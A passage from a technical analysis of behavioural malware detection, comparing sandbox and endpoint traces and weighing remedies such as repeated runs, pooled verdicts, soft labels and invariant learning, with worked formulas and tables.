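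By the same formula, a product can have a high total detection rate whether its last stage is strong or weak. It scores 99% if its static stages catch 95% of malware and its behavioural stage catches 80% of the rest, but also if those figures are 98% and 50%, or 98.8% and 17%.

AV-Comparatives publishes enough detail to roughly separate detection before execution from protection during or after it. It first scans each sample without running it, then runs the samples that the scans missed, with the internet available. A product fails if it does not prevent or reverse all the malware's changes within a set time. Scans with an internet connection caught 96.8% of samples on average, and final protection was 99.79%. About 320 of the 10,000 samples therefore got past the scans and 21 of those succeeded, so the products stopped about 93% of the samples that the scans missed. This figure ranges from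 about 76% for Malwarebytes to nearly 99% for Kaspersky.

This is much better than the 49.5% that Kaya and colleagues measured, and it is a good reason not to treat their models as stand-ins for commercial products. A commercial product can use many signals besides a trace of files, registry keys, processes and mutexes. But the two figures also come from different tasks:

- **Age of the malware.** AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested fully updated products at the beginning of March, so vendors had about a month to learn about each sample. Kaya and colleagues used runs from a sample's first 24 hours.
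- **Selection.** The 2018 collection leaves out programs that the vendor's product stopped while they were running. Kaya and colleagues therefore tested their models on malware that a commercial behavioural component had already allowed to finish, which is harder than the full set that reaches the last stage.
- **Machines.** The laboratory runs do not show how often a product would miss the same file on customers' machines, where its behaviour varies more.
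- **False alarms.** AV-Comparatives reports the number of false alarms and not an FPR, so nobody can tell what TPR the products would have at an FPR of 1%.

AV-Comparatives removed some samples that every product had detected, which made the remaining set harder and lowered the measured detection rates. On balance, a commercial product's last stage probably catches less than 93% of new malware on customers' machines, but no public test shows how much less.

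Other tests contain too few relevant samples to be conclusive. AVLab's *Recent Results in March 2026* (2026) covers 11 products and 334 malware samples. On average, the products blocked all the samples, but stopped 81% at the web layer and only 3%, or about ten samples, once the malware was running. A last stage with a true TPR of 74% would catch ten out of ten about one time in twenty. Ponte and colleagues object more broadly that product tests use closed sets of files and do not measure computing requirements or resistance to deliberate evasion.

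### When a vendor's own tests mislead it

A vendor can choose the wrong model even though it knows more about its product than an outside tester does. Suppose it trains pair-counting models on VirusTotal's sandbox traces and releases those that do best in the same sandbox. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, these models had a TPR of 92.6% in the sandbox and 7.5% on endpoints. Of the 915 malicious samples in the earlier example, they would catch 69 while raising 91 false alarms. Choosing the models that did best in Tencent's sandbox instead would have nearly doubled the endpoint TPR, to 14.2%, without retraining.

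Leaving out doubtful files also makes a detector look better. Researchers often discard samples on which antivirus engines disagree, because the labels may be wrong. When Kaya and colleagues removed test samples that between one and 19 engines had flagged, the endpoint-trained model's TPR rose from 49.5% to 66.9%. These samples made up 27.7% of the endpoint test set, and a detector in use must classify them too. Some of the discarded labels were probably wrong, so removing difficult programs does not explain the whole gain. Even so, a vendor that tested only on clear cases would expect far fewer misses than its customers would experience.

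Test results also go out of date. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 static detectors on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on files dated from 2019 to 2022. They used the F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best model fell from 0.99 on test files from the training period to 0.78 on the later files. MalConv also started at 0.99 but fell to 0.52, so the original test did not show which of the two would decline less.

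These were static models, but their decline also affects the behavioural stage. If the static stages catch 90% of malware instead of 95% and forward the rest, the behavioural detector receives twice as much malware. With a TPR of 50%, it would then miss 5% of all malware instead of 2.5%, even though its own detection rate had not changed.

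## Observing more runs of each program

A single trace of a sample may come from an unusual run. The most direct remedy is for the vendor to collect more runs before writing a detection rule, training a model or deciding whether to block the file. How much this helps depends on how the vendor uses the traces. In the 2018 endpoint collection, traces from a handful of machines were enough to write rules that matched most other runs of the same sample, but learned models gained much less from additional traces.

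### How many machines a rule needs

A behavioural rule usually matches an action whose parameter contains particular text. Complete parameters rarely recur across machines, so Avllazagaj and colleagues split them into *tokens* at the usual Windows separators, such as backslashes in paths and spaces in commands. About 70% of the rules in SIGMA, a public project for sharing rules that search system logs, contain at least one such token.

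The researchers first counted how many machines an analyst would need to collect every useful token. They ignored tokens that also occurred in benign traces and tokens that occurred on only one machine, which are often random. One run contained all the useful file-name tokens for 21% of the malware. Reaching 90% of the malware took 39 machines for file names and 17 for commands. The paper gives conflicting figures for paths: ten machines for 98% of the malware, and 11 for 90%. These numbers are on the low side, because the count starts with the traces that contain the most tokens, and an analyst can't know in advance which machines will produce those traces.

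But a rule does not need to include every token, as long as each run contains at least one token in the rule. In a second experiment, the researchers took the tokens from one run and counted how many of the sample's other runs those tokens matched. If some runs did not match, they added a trace from another randomly chosen machine in the same week and counted again. They averaged the results over ten repetitions.

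File-name tokens from a single run matched 82% of the other runs on average, and path tokens matched 77%. Using three machines raised the file-name figure to about 90%, and adding more helped little. The gains levelled off after four machines for commands and seven for paths.

Some arithmetic explains why the gains shrink so fast. If a token appears on a share $q$ of machines, the chance that the first $n$ machines all lack it and the next one has it is $q(1-q)^n$. The token then matches a share $q$ of the remaining runs, so the expected gain from that next machine is

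$$q^2(1-q)^n.$$

The first few machines reveal the common tokens, and the rare ones found later match few other runs. For a token that appears on half of all machines, the first machine adds 25 percentage points of coverage and the fourth only about 3. No machine adds more than 0.04 points for a token that appears on 2% of machines.

Rules that rely on a single token do worse, because most file-name tokens are random. Subdirectory names are a better choice. After excluding names that benign programs also use, an average of a quarter of a malware sample's subdirectory names appeared on every machine that ran it.

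These results apply only to rules that match text, and only to further runs of the same file. A vendor could block that file everywhere by its hash, without any behavioural rule. The rule becomes valuable when the same malware appears in a repackaged file, which the experiment did not test. It also gives no FPR on new benign software.

Avllazagaj and colleagues also tested when to run a sample again. They took a trace from the sample's first week and a second from the same machine one to four weeks later, and added the second trace's tokens to the rule from that date on. An early second run adds little new information, while a late one leaves an outdated rule in use for longer. For file names, a second run after three weeks worked best. It hardly changed the median coverage but considerably improved the worst cases. Commands benefited most from a second run in the fourth week. The researchers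 recommend repeating runs about every three weeks, but found that running a sample on more machines helps more than running it on more dates. A rerun comes too late for many customers, since about two thirds of an average malware sample's runs occur within 24 hours of its first appearance.

### Why learned models gain less

Kaya and colleagues varied the number of endpoint traces per sample in the training data of their pair-counting model.

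| Maximum traces per training sample | TPR at 1% FPR on endpoints |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 44.8% |
| 4 | 49.5% |
| 16 | 49.9% |

Raising the limit from one trace per sample to four adds 6.5 points, and raising it from four to sixteen adds another 0.4. The gain from two to four is oddly large compared with the gain from one to two, and some of it may be chance, since the test set has only about 400 malware samples. About 12% of the training samples had only one trace, so raising the limit did not affect them.

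A rule in the 2021 experiment had to recognise another run of a sample it came from. A learned model has to recognise samples that appeared after its training. Further traces of old malware can teach it which parts of that malware's behaviour are stable, but they contain nothing about the behaviour of new malware. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the difference. If traces of the same sample have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ traces from each of $n$ samples carry about as much information as

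$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent traces. With an invented correlation of 0.5, four traces per sample are worth 1.6 times as much as one, sixteen are worth 1.9 times as much, and no number of traces reaches a factor of two. Twice as many samples always would. This fits the finding that each doubling of the number of training samples added five or six points.

Adding a second sandbox helped even less. The pair-counting model detected 17.5% of endpoint malware when trained on both sandboxes, 17.3% with VirusTotal's alone and 16.7% with Tencent's alone. With both sandboxes, Neurlux detected 11.7% and Nebula 13.9%, each less than one percentage point above its result with the better single sandbox.

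One reason is that the two sandboxes are mostly more like each other than like a user's computer. Another is that the combined data rarely contained two runs of the same sample. Of roughly 71,000 malware samples in the two training sets, about 9,900 (14%) had traces from both sandboxes.

Combining the data also leaves the spurious features largely in place. The name "SogouExplorer" still occurs only in malware traces in the combined data. Tencent's data contain only about 60 benign samples with the name "Spotify", against some 1,300 malicious ones in VirusTotal's. A model can still learn to treat both names as signs of malware. The two-sandbox result is therefore weak evidence about what a vendor would gain by running every sample on several deliberately different machines. Nobody has tested that approach on endpoint traces from the same period.

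### Ways of obtaining more behaviour

Vendors and researchers have several means of seeing more of what a program can do.

| Method | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Varied virtual machines | Several runs per sample | Malware that avoids virtual machines |
| Realistic sandbox with simulated users | Constant upkeep | Software and habits the operator did not anticipate |
| Multipath exploration | The number of paths can double at every decision | Commands and files that only a remote server can supply |
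| Symbolic execution | Solving the conditions along each path | The same, and code too complex for the solver |
| Monitoring real machines | A large base of consenting customers | Malware that the product already blocks |

**Varied virtual machines** are the cheapest way to cover many samples. Avllazagaj and colleagues suggest running each sample on at least three and preferably seven, perhaps built with a generator such as SecGen, which creates randomised virtual machines for security courses. If a run takes two minutes, 10,000 samples a day need about 14 virtual machines for one run each and about 97 for seven, which a large vendor can afford. However, the numbers three and seven come from computers that belonged to different people. Generated machines probably differ less from one another, so it may take more of them to get the same coverage.

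Longer runs use machine time that could go to additional runs. *Does Every Second Count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) describes the time limit as a trade-off: a long limit reduces the number of samples a sandbox can analyse in a day, and a short one may stop the run before the malicious behaviour begins.

Analysts can run each sample fewer times if they combine traces from different samples of one family, as many practitioners do. When Andam and colleagues ran 205 samples of the remote-access tool NanoCore on a single virtual machine, 93 showed enough behaviour to analyse, which leaves plenty of traces to compare. The approach fails for a family like Phorpiex, where no sample showed enough. Analysts also need to know which family a sample belongs to, and Avllazagaj and colleagues cite an earlier finding that malware with only a generic label is 1.3 times as common as malware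 with a family name.

**A more realistic sandbox** may make malware act as it would on a victim's computer. *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) simulated clicks and typing and tuned its sandbox with a statistical model of the signs of use found on real computers, such as browser history. The researchers believe this captures malware's real behaviour. That is plausible for malware that checks for signs of a human user, but a realistic sandbox is less likely to help with a program like RobloxLauncher, which starts the game only if someone clicks the right item.

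A realistic sandbox also needs maintenance. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* classes removing virtual-machine traces as a one-time job, artificial ageing as a periodic one, and keeping up with the AI software on users' machines as a permanent one. The researchers tried to fake the signs of such software on a clean computer. Simple consistency checks exposed four of the five signs examined, and the fifth was left over from a real installation. Installing the real software should avoid such inconsistencies, but the operator then has to keep it up to date.

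A sandbox doesn't have to imitate a real computer perfectly to be useful. Check Point Research's *The Cat and Mouse Game* points out that malware abandons its attack when it mistakes a victim's computer for a sandbox. A more realistic sandbox therefore pushes attackers towards stricter checks, which causes them to miss more victims.

A realistic configuration can make a detector less reliable, though, if it stays the same across training runs, as the Spotify example showed. Changing the installed programs from run to run should make any single program's name a weaker clue. Kaya and colleagues could not try this because they did not control either sandbox, and they call the right configuration for training data an open question.

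**Multipath exploration** reveals more of a program's behaviour by following both branches of decisions that depend on input from its environment, such as the date. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda proposed the method in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (2007). When the program reaches such a decision, the system saves a snapshot and follows one branch, then later returns to the snapshot and follows the other. Moser and colleagues found that many malware samples behaved differently depending on such input.

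A program with $n$ independent two-way decisions has up to $2^n$ paths. Twenty decisions give more than a million paths, which would take two years to explore at a minute each. Avllazagaj and colleagues consider path exploration too slow for large-scale use, but suggest that it could replace runs on different machines and dates. That seems too optimistic, because exploring a file's paths cannot reveal a component that the operator has not yet sent.

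*PyFEX* (2026) applies a related idea, forced execution, to malware written in Python. At each decision, it starts another process to follow the other branch, whether or not the condition holds, and it does the same in any code the program unpacks as it runs. It therefore doesn't need to work out which inputs lead to each branch. However, forcing branches may produce behaviour that is impossible on any real machine, and a detector trained on these runs would learn from that behaviour.

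A more selective approach bypasses only the checks that stopped a program early. Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion*, gave language models the record of a run that stopped early and had them propose rules for getting the sandbox past the check. The system then ran the sample again and fed any failure back to the model, for up to three rounds. The best combination of model and prompt exposed new behaviour in 92 of 334 evasive samples (27.5%), and all 16 combinations together did so in 264 (79%).

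The analysis took 13,778 sandbox runs, about 41 per sample, and 765 hours in total. At that rate, one machine could process around ten samples a day. That is faster than an analyst who takes days over one sample, but far too slow to process everything a vendor receives.

The 79% may also be too high. Sui and colleagues first ran each sample at least four times, because even an unchanged sandbox did not always record the same behaviour, and used the run with the most behaviour signatures as the baseline. A signature seen only in one of the other initial runs would therefore count as new if it appeared again later. With about 40 runs per sample, a few such signatures should appear by chance, although the researchers also required the rule to have taken effect. The most common new signature, a query of the keyboard layout, appeared in 109 samples and is weak evidence of malice. The sandbox also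 had no internet access, so behaviour that depends on an operator's commands did not appear.

**Symbolic execution** calculates which inputs would lead the program down a given path. Suppose a program acts only after 3 April and only if a certain file exists. The analysis treats the date $d$ and the presence of the file $u$ as unknowns, collects the condition

$$(d > 3\ \text{April}) \land (u = 1),$$

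and asks a solver for values that satisfy it. The analyst learns what triggers the behaviour as well as what it is, which forced execution doesn't reveal. But paths multiply here too, and *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey, identifies the solver as the main bottleneck on large programs. Concolic execution, which uses an ordinary run to guide the search, reduces the solver's work without removing the problem. No method can find every trigger in every program, even in principle. For one important sample that seems to be waiting for a date, symbolic execution may still be worth the effort.

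**Monitoring real machines** avoids having to guess what users' computers contain and what their owners click. Avllazagaj and colleagues consider it the most accurate source. They argue that it is ethical because the customers had agreed to share data and started the programs themselves, so the recording added no harm. However, the vendor must block a file as soon as it recognises the file as malware, which ends the traces. Malware that takes over the core of the operating system can hide from the recorder, and a file made for one victim will never produce traces from several machines. Waiting for traces from seven machines before writing a rule could also mean that as many as seven customers' computers are infected first, which is not a risk in a laboratory.

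### Pooling verdicts across machines

A vendor that receives verdicts from many machines can combine them. The following calculation is an illustration that assumes independent errors. Five customers run the same file, and on each run the detector has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1%, close to the best endpoint result on the 2018 data. If $p$ is the probability of a flag on one run, the probability of at least $m$ flags in five is

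$$P(\text{at least } m) = \sum_{j=m}^{5} \binom{5}{j} p^j (1-p)^{5-j}.$$

If the vendor blocks a file after any flag, it catches 97% of malware but also blocks 4.9% of benign programs. If it requires at least two flags, it catches 81% and blocks only 0.1%. On these figures, requiring two flags catches far more malware and blocks far fewer benign programs than relying on a single run.

Real errors are correlated across machines because all the machines run the same model, with the same gaps in its training data and the same wrong labels. On endpoints, Kaya and colleagues' model caught 56.8% of the malware that belonged to a named family but only 23.9% of the rest, so some kinds of malware are hard to detect on every machine. The Windows Defender patches that resemble malware resemble it on every customer's machines. The machines may also share a version of Windows or a company's settings,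 and a remote server's outage affects all of them at once.

Suppose, for example, that a detector always catches 40% of malware, always misses another 40%, and catches the remaining 20% half the time. It also always flags 0.5% of benign programs and flags the others at random, just often enough to bring its false positive rate to 1%.

| Policy | TPR, independent | FPR, independent | TPR, correlated | FPR, correlated |
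|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 50% | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| Any of five flagged | 97% | 4.9% | 59% | 3.0% |
| At least two of five flagged | 81% | 0.1% | 56% | 0.5% |

Requiring two flags still beats a single run, but most of the benefit is lost. If the detector gave every run of a file the same verdict, pooling runs would change nothing. No published test appears to have measured where real detectors fall between these extremes. The score variation on the 2018 traces suggests that the answer depends on the malware, since some samples scored almost the same everywhere.

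Averaging the scores has a similar limit, because it improves detection only when the malware's mean score is above the threshold. The earlier hypothetical malware has a mean score of 0.70, and at a threshold of 0.65 a single run misses it 31% of the time. If the runs are independent, the average of five has a standard deviation of $0.10/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.045$ and misses it only 13% of the time. But if the mean is 0.60, averaging five runs lowers the detection rate from 31% to 13%.

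Pooling also detects malware too late to protect the first victims. If errors are independent, the second flag takes four runs on average at a TPR of 50%, and about twelve at the 17% TPR of a sandbox-trained detector. The product could act on each machine as soon as it flags a run there, but that customer would then face the ordinary 1% FPR. The vendor can later tell the earlier victims to clean their machines, though this won't recover a stolen password. A vendor that pools runs from its own virtual machines puts no customer at risk, but it loses the main advantage of endpoint traces.

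### High variability as a warning sign

Avllazagaj and colleagues propose treating a large spread in the number of file creations as a sign of malware. The median interquartile range (IQR) is about 34 for malware and under 2 for benign programs, but the number of false alarms depends on how many benign programs have a large spread. An appendix to the paper gives these shares.

| Action | Malware with an IQR above 5 | PUPs | Benign programs |
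|---|---|---|---|
| File creation | 71% | 36% | 35% |
| Registry modification | 58% | 42% | 22% |
| Process load | 34% | 6% | 1% |

A detector that flagged every sample with a file-creation IQR above 5 would flag about a third of benign programs. The number of process loads separates the classes much better. Without using file names, a cut-off of 5 on that measure would flag 34% of malware and about 1% of benign programs.

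This is a promising signal, but nobody chose the cut-off on one set of samples and tested it on another, and the labels date from 2019. It is unclear how much of that 34% an ordinary behavioural detector would catch anyway. The measure also needs many runs. Each sample in the study ran on at least ten machines, so ten customers might already have run new malware by the time a vendor could calculate a comparable figure for it.

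Attackers could respond by making their malware perform the same number of actions on every machine. If they also kept the names it uses constant, it would be easier to write rules that match it. They could instead vary the names, as Glupteba did while creating about the same number of files on each machine. A vendor would then have to track variation in names too, but the names used by benign programs also vary between machines.

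## Training detectors to tolerate variation

Since further runs of old malware add little to a learned model, Kaya and colleagues also changed how they trained the model. They used traces from users' machines (endpoints), adjusted the mix of malware in the training data, softened doubtful labels, and trained the model to treat two runs of the same sample alike. Training on endpoint traces instead of sandbox traces raised the pair-counting model's true positive rate by about 33 percentage points. The other changes together raised it by about five points for the sandbox-trained model and two for the endpoint-trained one.

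### Training on traces from users' machines

Kaya and colleagues point out that usually only antivirus vendors can collect endpoint traces, because this requires software that records behaviour on customers' computers and sends the records back (telemetry), a user agreement that permits this, and enough customers to encounter new malware.

The number of customers seriously limits how many malware traces even a vendor can collect. The 2018 collection covered 5.4 million machines, and about 900 of its samples count as malware under Kaya and colleagues' labels, or one for every 6,000 machines over roughly six months. A vendor could get more from the same machines by including samples that ran on fewer than ten of them, which Avllazagaj and colleagues left out. Beyond that, it would need more customers, more time or a product that prevents fewer infections, because each of these traces comes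 from an infection that the product failed to prevent.

Training on more malware samples raised the pair-counting model's TPR from 35% with about 125 samples to 41% with about 250 and 46% with about 500. The second doubling helped almost as much as the first, but three measurements are not enough to tell where the gains would level off.

These rates are for a freshly trained model. The test samples appeared within about four months of the training cut-off, and Kaya and colleagues consider their six months of data too short to measure concept drift. To keep the model current, a vendor would have to continue collecting and labelling traces. Saul and colleagues found that monthly retraining raised a static detector's average TPR from 93.6% to 95.8%, but they describe the expert labelling this requires as costly and slow. There is no comparable figure for a behavioural detector on endpoints.

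Training a detector on traces from a single real machine may work less well than training it on sandbox traces alone. Xiao and colleagues tested five anomaly detectors that work from system logs. When they trained the detectors in a Windows sandbox and attacked the same sandbox, the average AUC was 86.7%. When they trained the detectors on one real user's computer instead, it fell to 59.9%. The user made network connections and downloaded files, as the attacker did, so the attack no longer looked unusual. The test covered only one attack and one user, and it moved detectors from a real machine to a sandbox, while vendors need to move them from a sandbox to real machines. Even so, it suggests that not all endpoint data is suitable for training.

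Some customers' contracts or local regulations forbid sending logs off their machines at all. *Federated learning* avoids the transfer. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a central server. In the standard scheme, the server averages them,

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k,$$

where $w_k$ are the parameters from site $k$ and $n_k$ is its share of the $n$ training samples, and returns the result for another round. *Federated Cyber Defense* (2025) tested this for ransomware and other malware on distributed servers. The shared model performed about as well as one trained on pooled data and clearly better than models trained on one server. The paper recommends the method, on the platform of a company called Sherpa.ai, to vendors with millions of endpoints. That is a big step from an experiment with servers, but privacy rules alone need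 not rule out endpoint training.

### Fine-tuning when endpoint traces are scarce

A vendor with only a few endpoint traces can train a model on sandbox traces first and then adjust it. The detector has two parts. An encoder turns a trace $x$ into a vector called an *embedding*, and a final layer $g$ turns the embedding into a score:

$$f(x) = g(\mathrm{enc}(x)).$$

Kaya and colleagues compared adjusting only $g$, adjusting the whole network, and training a new model from scratch on the endpoint traces. With less than about 30% of the endpoint samples (at most 150 pieces of malware), adjusting only $g$ gave a TPR 3 to 5 points higher than the alternatives. With more data, it did much worse than training from scratch. Adjusting the whole network was generally the worst choice.

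The first method's success suggests that the sandbox-trained encoder had learned some useful information about program behaviour but that the final layer weighted it badly. About a hundred malware samples may be enough to correct the weights in one layer but not in a whole network. With more data, the fixed encoder becomes a limitation because it learned nothing about behaviour that the sandbox never recorded. This account does not explain why adjusting every layer did so poorly.

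The head start helps less than doubling the endpoint data would. It would matter to a vendor that has just begun to collect telemetry, but would make very little difference to an established one.

### Changing the mix of malware

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all samples, so common families dominate. If family $s$ makes up a share $p_s$ of the training malware and the model's average loss on it is $L_s$, the malware part of the loss is

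$$L = \sum_s p_s L_s.$$

The Virut family made up 10% of the malware in the sandbox training data and Emotet 0.3%, so Virut counted more than 30 times as much. Emotet made up 7.6% of the test malware on endpoints, where it was one of the largest families.

Kaya and colleagues first tried giving every family the same number of samples, but TPR on endpoints fell from 16.7% to 15.9% for the pair-counting model and from 10.2% to 8.6% for Neurlux. The sandbox data contained more than 700 families, compared with about 100 in the endpoint training set. Equal weighting gave each family about 0.14% of the total, which left the families in the endpoint set with at most a seventh combined and halved Emotet's share.

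Equal weighting also gives a family with a few samples as much influence as Virut, which has several thousand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a similar weakness in *group distributionally robust optimisation*, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Loss estimates for small groups are noisy, so a model can overfit to them. The method also does not protect groups that are essentially absent from training, such as the Chindo family in the sandbox data.

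The second attempt matched the family shares of the sandbox samples to those of the endpoint training set. If a family's share is $p_s$ among the sandbox samples and $q_s$ in the endpoint training set, each of its sandbox samples has to appear $q_s/p_s$ times as often as before. For Emotet that is about 25 times, assuming that its share of the endpoint training data was close to its share of the test data. The TPR rose to 20.0% for pair counting and 11.4% for Neurlux. The pair-counting model's AUC rose only from 78.4% to 78.6%, so its overall ranking of malware above benign programs improved little. The gain came at low false-positive rates, where the threshold is set.

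For vendors without endpoint data, Kaya and colleagues suggest taking the endpoint shares from threat-intelligence platforms, which track the malware in circulation. However, if static checks catch nearly all of a family, it can be common in circulation but rare at the behavioural stage.

A vendor could also match the mix without family names by filtering the training files as Ponte and colleagues do in their pipeline. The vendor passes the files through the static model and trains the behavioural stage only on those that fall between the two cut-offs. Ponte and colleagues report that this saves training time with limited effect on detection. It would also select difficult malware that has no family name, whereas family matching has to treat all unnamed malware as one group. The static model must have been trained on different files, however, or nearly all of them would fall outside the cut-offs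 and the few it forwarded would be unrepresentative. Nobody has tested this filtering on endpoint traces.

### Labels that express doubt

A file that six antivirus engines flag gets the same malware label as one that sixty engines flag, and a file that five engines flag counts as harmless. Kaya and colleagues replaced these labels with a *soft label* between 0 and 1 in the endpoint training data. If $d$ engines flag the file, its label is

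$$y = \min\left(\left(\frac{d}{20}\right)^{0.75},\ 1\right).$$

For $d = 6$ this gives $0.3^{0.75} \approx 0.41$ instead of 1.

| Engines that flag the file | Ordinary label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 20 or more | 1 | 1 |

The size of each training correction depends on $y - f(x)$, the difference between the label and the model's score. If the model scores the file with six detections at 0.41, the ordinary label of 1 still produces an upward correction of 0.59, and training continues to push the score towards 1, even if that means fitting irrelevant details of the trace. The soft label of 0.41 produces no correction.

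The Roblox samples from the endpoint training set show the possible benefit. If the six with malware labels had exactly six detections each and the other 13 had none, the average Roblox label would fall from 0.32 to 0.13. A model that recognised only the publisher would then have much less basis for raising an alarm.

Soft labels raised the pair-counting model's TPR from 49.5% to 50.6% and Neurlux's from 43.5% to 49.2%. Kaya and colleagues attribute Neurlux's larger gain to its greater complexity, which makes it more prone to memorising wrong labels. After the change, the two designs were only 1.4 points apart, so pair counting's original lead on endpoints may have come mostly from its resistance to wrong labels. The researchers chose the constants 20 and 0.75 without careful tuning, so another curve might do better.

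The formula cannot distinguish a file that six engines wrongly flag from new malware that only six engines detect so far. It gives both 0.41, even though new malware is what a behavioural detector is meant to catch. Kaya and colleagues had to use later detection counts for about three quarters of their endpoint training samples, which gave more engines time to detect new malware. A vendor that labels samples within days would confuse the two cases more often.

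### Learning what two runs have in common

*Invariant learning* addresses behaviour variability directly. The training data include pairs of traces from the same sample, and the model receives a penalty if their embeddings differ. Kaya and colleagues measured the similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a set $D$ of pairs $(x, x')$, the extra loss is

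$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x') \in D} \cos(\mathrm{enc}(x), \mathrm{enc}(x')),$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty.

For example, a file infector might attack SogouExplorer in Tencent's sandbox and Spotify in VirusTotal's. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, the first representing "modifies other programs" and the other two representing the program names. An encoder that relies heavily on the names might produce $(1, 2, 0)$ in one sandbox and $(1, 0, 2)$ in the other, with a cosine of $1/5 = 0.2$. If it reduces the weight of the names to a quarter, the embeddings become $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0.5)$, and the cosine rises to $1/1.25 = 0.8$. With $\alpha = 0.32$, the change lowers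 this pair's contribution to the loss by $0.32 \times 0.6 \approx 0.19$. Training will therefore reduce the weight of the names as long as this raises the classification loss by less than that amount.

If $\alpha$ is too large, the easiest solution is to give every program the same embedding, which makes all pairs agree perfectly but leaves the detector useless. *Contrastive learning* guards against this by also pushing apart the embeddings of inputs from different classes. *Towards Low-Latency and Adaptive Ransomware Detection Using Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes the usual version, in which the similar input is an altered copy of the original, such as a cropped photograph. For malware, a real second run seems a better choice, because removing actions from a trace may remove the malicious ones, whereas a cropped photograph of a cat usually still shows a cat.

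For the sandbox-trained model, Kaya and colleagues used about 15,000 samples that had run in both sandboxes. For the endpoint-trained model, they drew random pairs from the 88% of samples with more than one trace. The starting models, at $\alpha = 0$, already included family matching or soft labels. The table gives the pair-counting model's TPR on endpoints.

| Training traces | $\alpha = 0$ | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
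|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent sandbox | 20.0% | 19.1% | 20.5% | 21.6% | 20.6% |
| Endpoints | 50.6% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 51.1% | 51.8% |

The best results, 21.6% and 51.8%, are the rates of about 22% and 52% that the study reports for its remedies combined.

A separate classifier could identify a trace's sandbox from its embedding 94% of the time before the penalty was applied and 74% afterwards. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the embeddings still contained plenty of information about the sandbox.

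On the public leaderboard that Kaya and colleagues maintain, family matching and invariant learning lowered the sandbox-trained model's TPR from 93.2% to 69.0% in Tencent's sandbox and from 63.5% to 57.6% in VirusTotal's. A vendor that tested only in sandboxes would have rejected this version, even though it works better on customers' machines. The endpoint-trained model's TPR stayed low in both sandboxes, at 10.0% and 19.6%, so training it to tolerate differences between users' machines did not make it tolerate the differences between those machines and a sandbox.

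### Why steadier scores caught little more malware

For the endpoint-trained model, invariant learning reduced the average score deviation between runs of the same benign program from 5.6 points to 0.8, but the deviation for malware stayed at about 9.9.

Kaya and colleagues suggest that malware's behaviour may vary too much for the model to ignore the differences. The mix of benign and malware pairs could also be responsible. About 16,500 of the 17,000 endpoint training samples are benign, so unless the researchers balanced the pairs, about 97% came from benign programs. The model could then avoid nearly all of the penalty without making its malware scores any steadier.

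Steady benign scores can still help, since they allow a lower threshold at the same FPR. But the spread of benign scores has two sources:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{between programs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between runs}}.$$

Suppose benign scores average 0.13, as they did on endpoints, and the standard deviation between programs is 0.15, an invented figure. A deviation of 0.056 between runs brings the total to 0.160. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold for a 1% FPR would be $0.13 + 2.33 \times 0.160 \approx 0.50$. Reducing the deviation between runs to 0.008 removes nearly all of that variation, but lowers the total only to 0.150 and the threshold to 0.48. If malware scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lower threshold would add about two points to the TPR.

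Steadier scores cannot prevent false positives on benign programs that resemble malware on every machine, such as the Defender patches, or missed detections of malware whose average score is below the threshold.

Some differences between environments are also worth keeping. Kaya and colleagues give the example of a malware family that evades one sandbox but not the other. One trace then contains the attack and the other contains almost nothing, but the penalty pulls their embeddings together. The model has to either discount the malicious actions or treat a nearly empty trace as malware. Treating it as malware would reinforce the false association between short traces and malware that sandbox training already produces. The researchers propose selective invariance, which would ignore only unhelpful differences, but they have not built it.

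### Are the gains larger than chance?

With about 400 malware samples in the endpoint test set, the endpoint-trained model's total gain of 2.3 points amounts to nine samples, and the sandbox-trained model's gain of 4.9 points to about 20. The margin of error of roughly five points on a single TPR is too pessimistic for judging these gains, because the old and new models classified the same samples. What matters is how many verdicts changed. If the new model catches $b$ samples that the old one missed and misses $c$ that the old one caught, a rough test is

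$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

Chance alone seldom produces a value above 2. The study reports the net gain, $b-c$, but not the number of changed verdicts, $b+c$, so the table uses two assumed values of $b+c$.

| Change | Net gain in samples | $z$ if 40 verdicts changed | $z$ if 80 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, pair counting | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All remedies, endpoint-trained pair counting | 9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
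| All remedies, sandbox-trained pair counting | 20 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Soft labels, Neurlux | 23 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

This is only an approximation because the reported rates are averages over 20 models, and it is probably too generous. Verdicts on samples of the same family tend to change together, so a gain of nine samples could come from a single family. Kaya and colleagues also chose the best of five values of $\alpha$ on the test data. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the sandbox-trained model's TPR dropped by 0.9 points before rising again. This looks like noise, so other changes of about a point could be noise too.

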